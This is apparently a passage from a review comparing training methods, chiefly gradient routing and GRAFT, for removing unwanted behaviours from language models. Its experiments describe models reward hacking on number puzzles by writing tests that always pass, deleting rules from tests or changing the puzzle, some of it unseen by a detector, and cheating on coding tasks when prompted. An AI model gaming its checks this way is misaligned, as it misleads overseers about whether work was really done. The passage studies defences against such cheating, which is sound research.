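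*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets bad examples change only chosen parts of the network. It multiplies the gradients by masks that depend on the example. A mask of 1 lets an update through and a mask of 0 blocks it. The masks themselves don't change the network's output. Developers can add spare neurons, direct the updates from bad examples to them, and delete them after training.

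Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing worked better than leaving the labelled ones out of training. They attribute this to absorption, in which the chosen parameters also learn related material that nobody labelled. In another model, they routed updates for the word "California" to one activation dimension, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Florida.

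Absorption matters when a detector misses some cheating. If what the network learns from detected cheating is confined to removable parameters, what it learns from undetected cheating might end up there too. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called GRAFT, which adds two groups of neurons to a language model. Runs flagged by the detector update only the "forget" group, and all other runs update both groups. The reward doesn't depend on the detector's output, so the policy gains nothing by evading the detector. Developers delete the forget group before deployment.

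### Comparisons with penalties and with one another

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles in which it had to return both a solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by removing a rule from the test, or by changing the puzzle. The detector recognised only the first method. When training included a penalty, the model stopped writing tests that always passed, but it removed a rule from the test in about 26% of runs.

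Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the models solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. In up to 38% of runs during GRAFT training, the full model wrote tests that always passed. Deleting the forget group reduced cheating of every kind almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. Adding both groups of neurons without routing the updates left cheating at about 22%.

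The undetected kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT training. Ward and colleagues suggest that a policy that can already earn the reward by detectable cheating has less to gain from discovering another method. If so, part of the benefit comes from allowing the detected cheating to continue, and absorption may have little to do with it. They call their evidence for absorption weak.

In another test of GRAFT, Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on records of other models' coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the one trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, the cheating rate was below about 5% for most methods, so the test hardly separated them. Each method had only one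 training run.

These experiments do not show how often GRAFT would outperform a penalty in practice, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose reinforcement learning tasks on which penalties fail. GRAFT also often gave worse task performance than a penalty. The two can work together, as in six small test environments where the researchers used gradient routing for most training runs and a penalty for the rest, with the forget group switched off for the penalty runs.

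Africa and Holmes tested GRAFT independently, on harmful advice and unusual artistic tastes. It left less of the unwanted behaviour than their own token-based method in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model. But it could also remove behaviour they wanted to keep. On Gemma, 13% of answers about sports still gave historical background with GRAFT, compared with 89% with their method. Africa and Holmes labelled every harmful example, whereas Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT for detectors that miss some.

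The table compares the four methods with the most direct evidence.

| Method | What developers need in advance | Tests outside the training data | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Harmful answers, for the targeted version only | New kinds of jailbreak | 2.6 points on MMLU for Llama 3, more on some other models |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the behaviour | Unrelated questions and new system prompts | Often small, but it can weaken desired habits |
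| Preventative steering | Examples with and without the behaviour | A version of the puzzles that ruled out cheating | Fewer puzzles solved than with GRAFT |
| Gradient routing | Labels for at least some of the behaviour | New coding tasks and prompts that request cheating | Can remove much of a desired habit |

None of these comparisons includes recontextualisation or concept ablation fine-tuning, and none tests latent adversarial training against inoculation prompting or gradient routing. The percentages from separate studies cannot be used to rank the methods, because the jailbreak studies attack a model that already refuses, while the inoculation and routing studies start with flawed training data or rewards. Recontextualisation also needs a description of the misbehaviour in advance, and concept ablation needs a direction or feature that encodes it.
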